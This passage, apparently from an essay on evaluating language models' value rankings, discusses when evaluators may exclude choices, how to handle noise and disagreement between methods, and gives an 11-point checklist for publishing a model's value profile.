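If all methods must agree, one bad method can block a sound result. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, someone chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, but has to read it in a dark room. For a model, an evaluator could reasonably exclude answers cut off by a length limit, or choices that depend on the position of the options. The evidence must be independent of the disagreement itself,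 or the evaluator could discard any method that gave an unwelcome answer.

Bernheim and Rangel reject asking people which of their conflicting choices to respect, because the answer would be another choice, made in its own circumstances, and could conflict with the others. Asking a model which of its profiles is the real one has the same weakness.

The rule also needs to allow for noise. Read literally, it would treat a model that picks honesty over privacy 99 times out of 100 as undecided because of the one exception, and nearly every other comparison would be undecided too. A more sensible test is whether each method clearly favours one value after accounting for chance.

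Agreement should therefore be required for individual claims, not for whole profiles. A profile whose results change with option order or paraphrase still isn't ready to publish. A general claim that honesty ranks above privacy needs support from every independent method. A developer who has to settle an undecided comparison, such as honesty against care in a counselling app, should test the model in that app.

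### A checklist for a published profile

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper's checklist for benchmark designers includes stating what a definition leaves out and checking how much the required answer format affects the results.

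Value profiles have no answer key, so they need some further items. One comes from clinical psychology, where testers check whether someone's responses are usable before interpreting them. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) recommends the same order for language models. The check has to cover each method separately because, in Hung's results, the verbal points offer produced usable answers 92% of the time and the direct question about trade-offs only 72%. Claude also answered zero to every trade-off question that Hung could score.

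A published profile should:

1. State whether it describes the model in general or in one named use, and define each value, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Identify the model version, test dates, background instructions, language, temperature and reasoning setting. If the developer offers the model only under an undated name, mention that too.
3. Include every prompt and its answer options, and report how often the model answered "equal" or "it depends" if those replies were available.
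4. Give the share of usable answers and refusals for each method, ahead of any rankings.
5. Show how much the results changed with exact repeats, paraphrases and each order of the options.
6. Name the person or program that scored any free text, and report how well the scores matched independent human judgements.
7. Present each method's results separately, with margins of error, and explain which methods are similar enough to count as one.
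8. List the comparisons on which all the independent methods agree, and mark the others as undecided.
9. Explain which results the evaluator excluded, on what evidence, and whether the rule for excluding them was in place beforehand.
10. Compare the profile with a sample of the model's behaviour in the intended use, or state beside the rankings that no such comparison exists.
11. Say which changes to the model or its instructions would require a new test.
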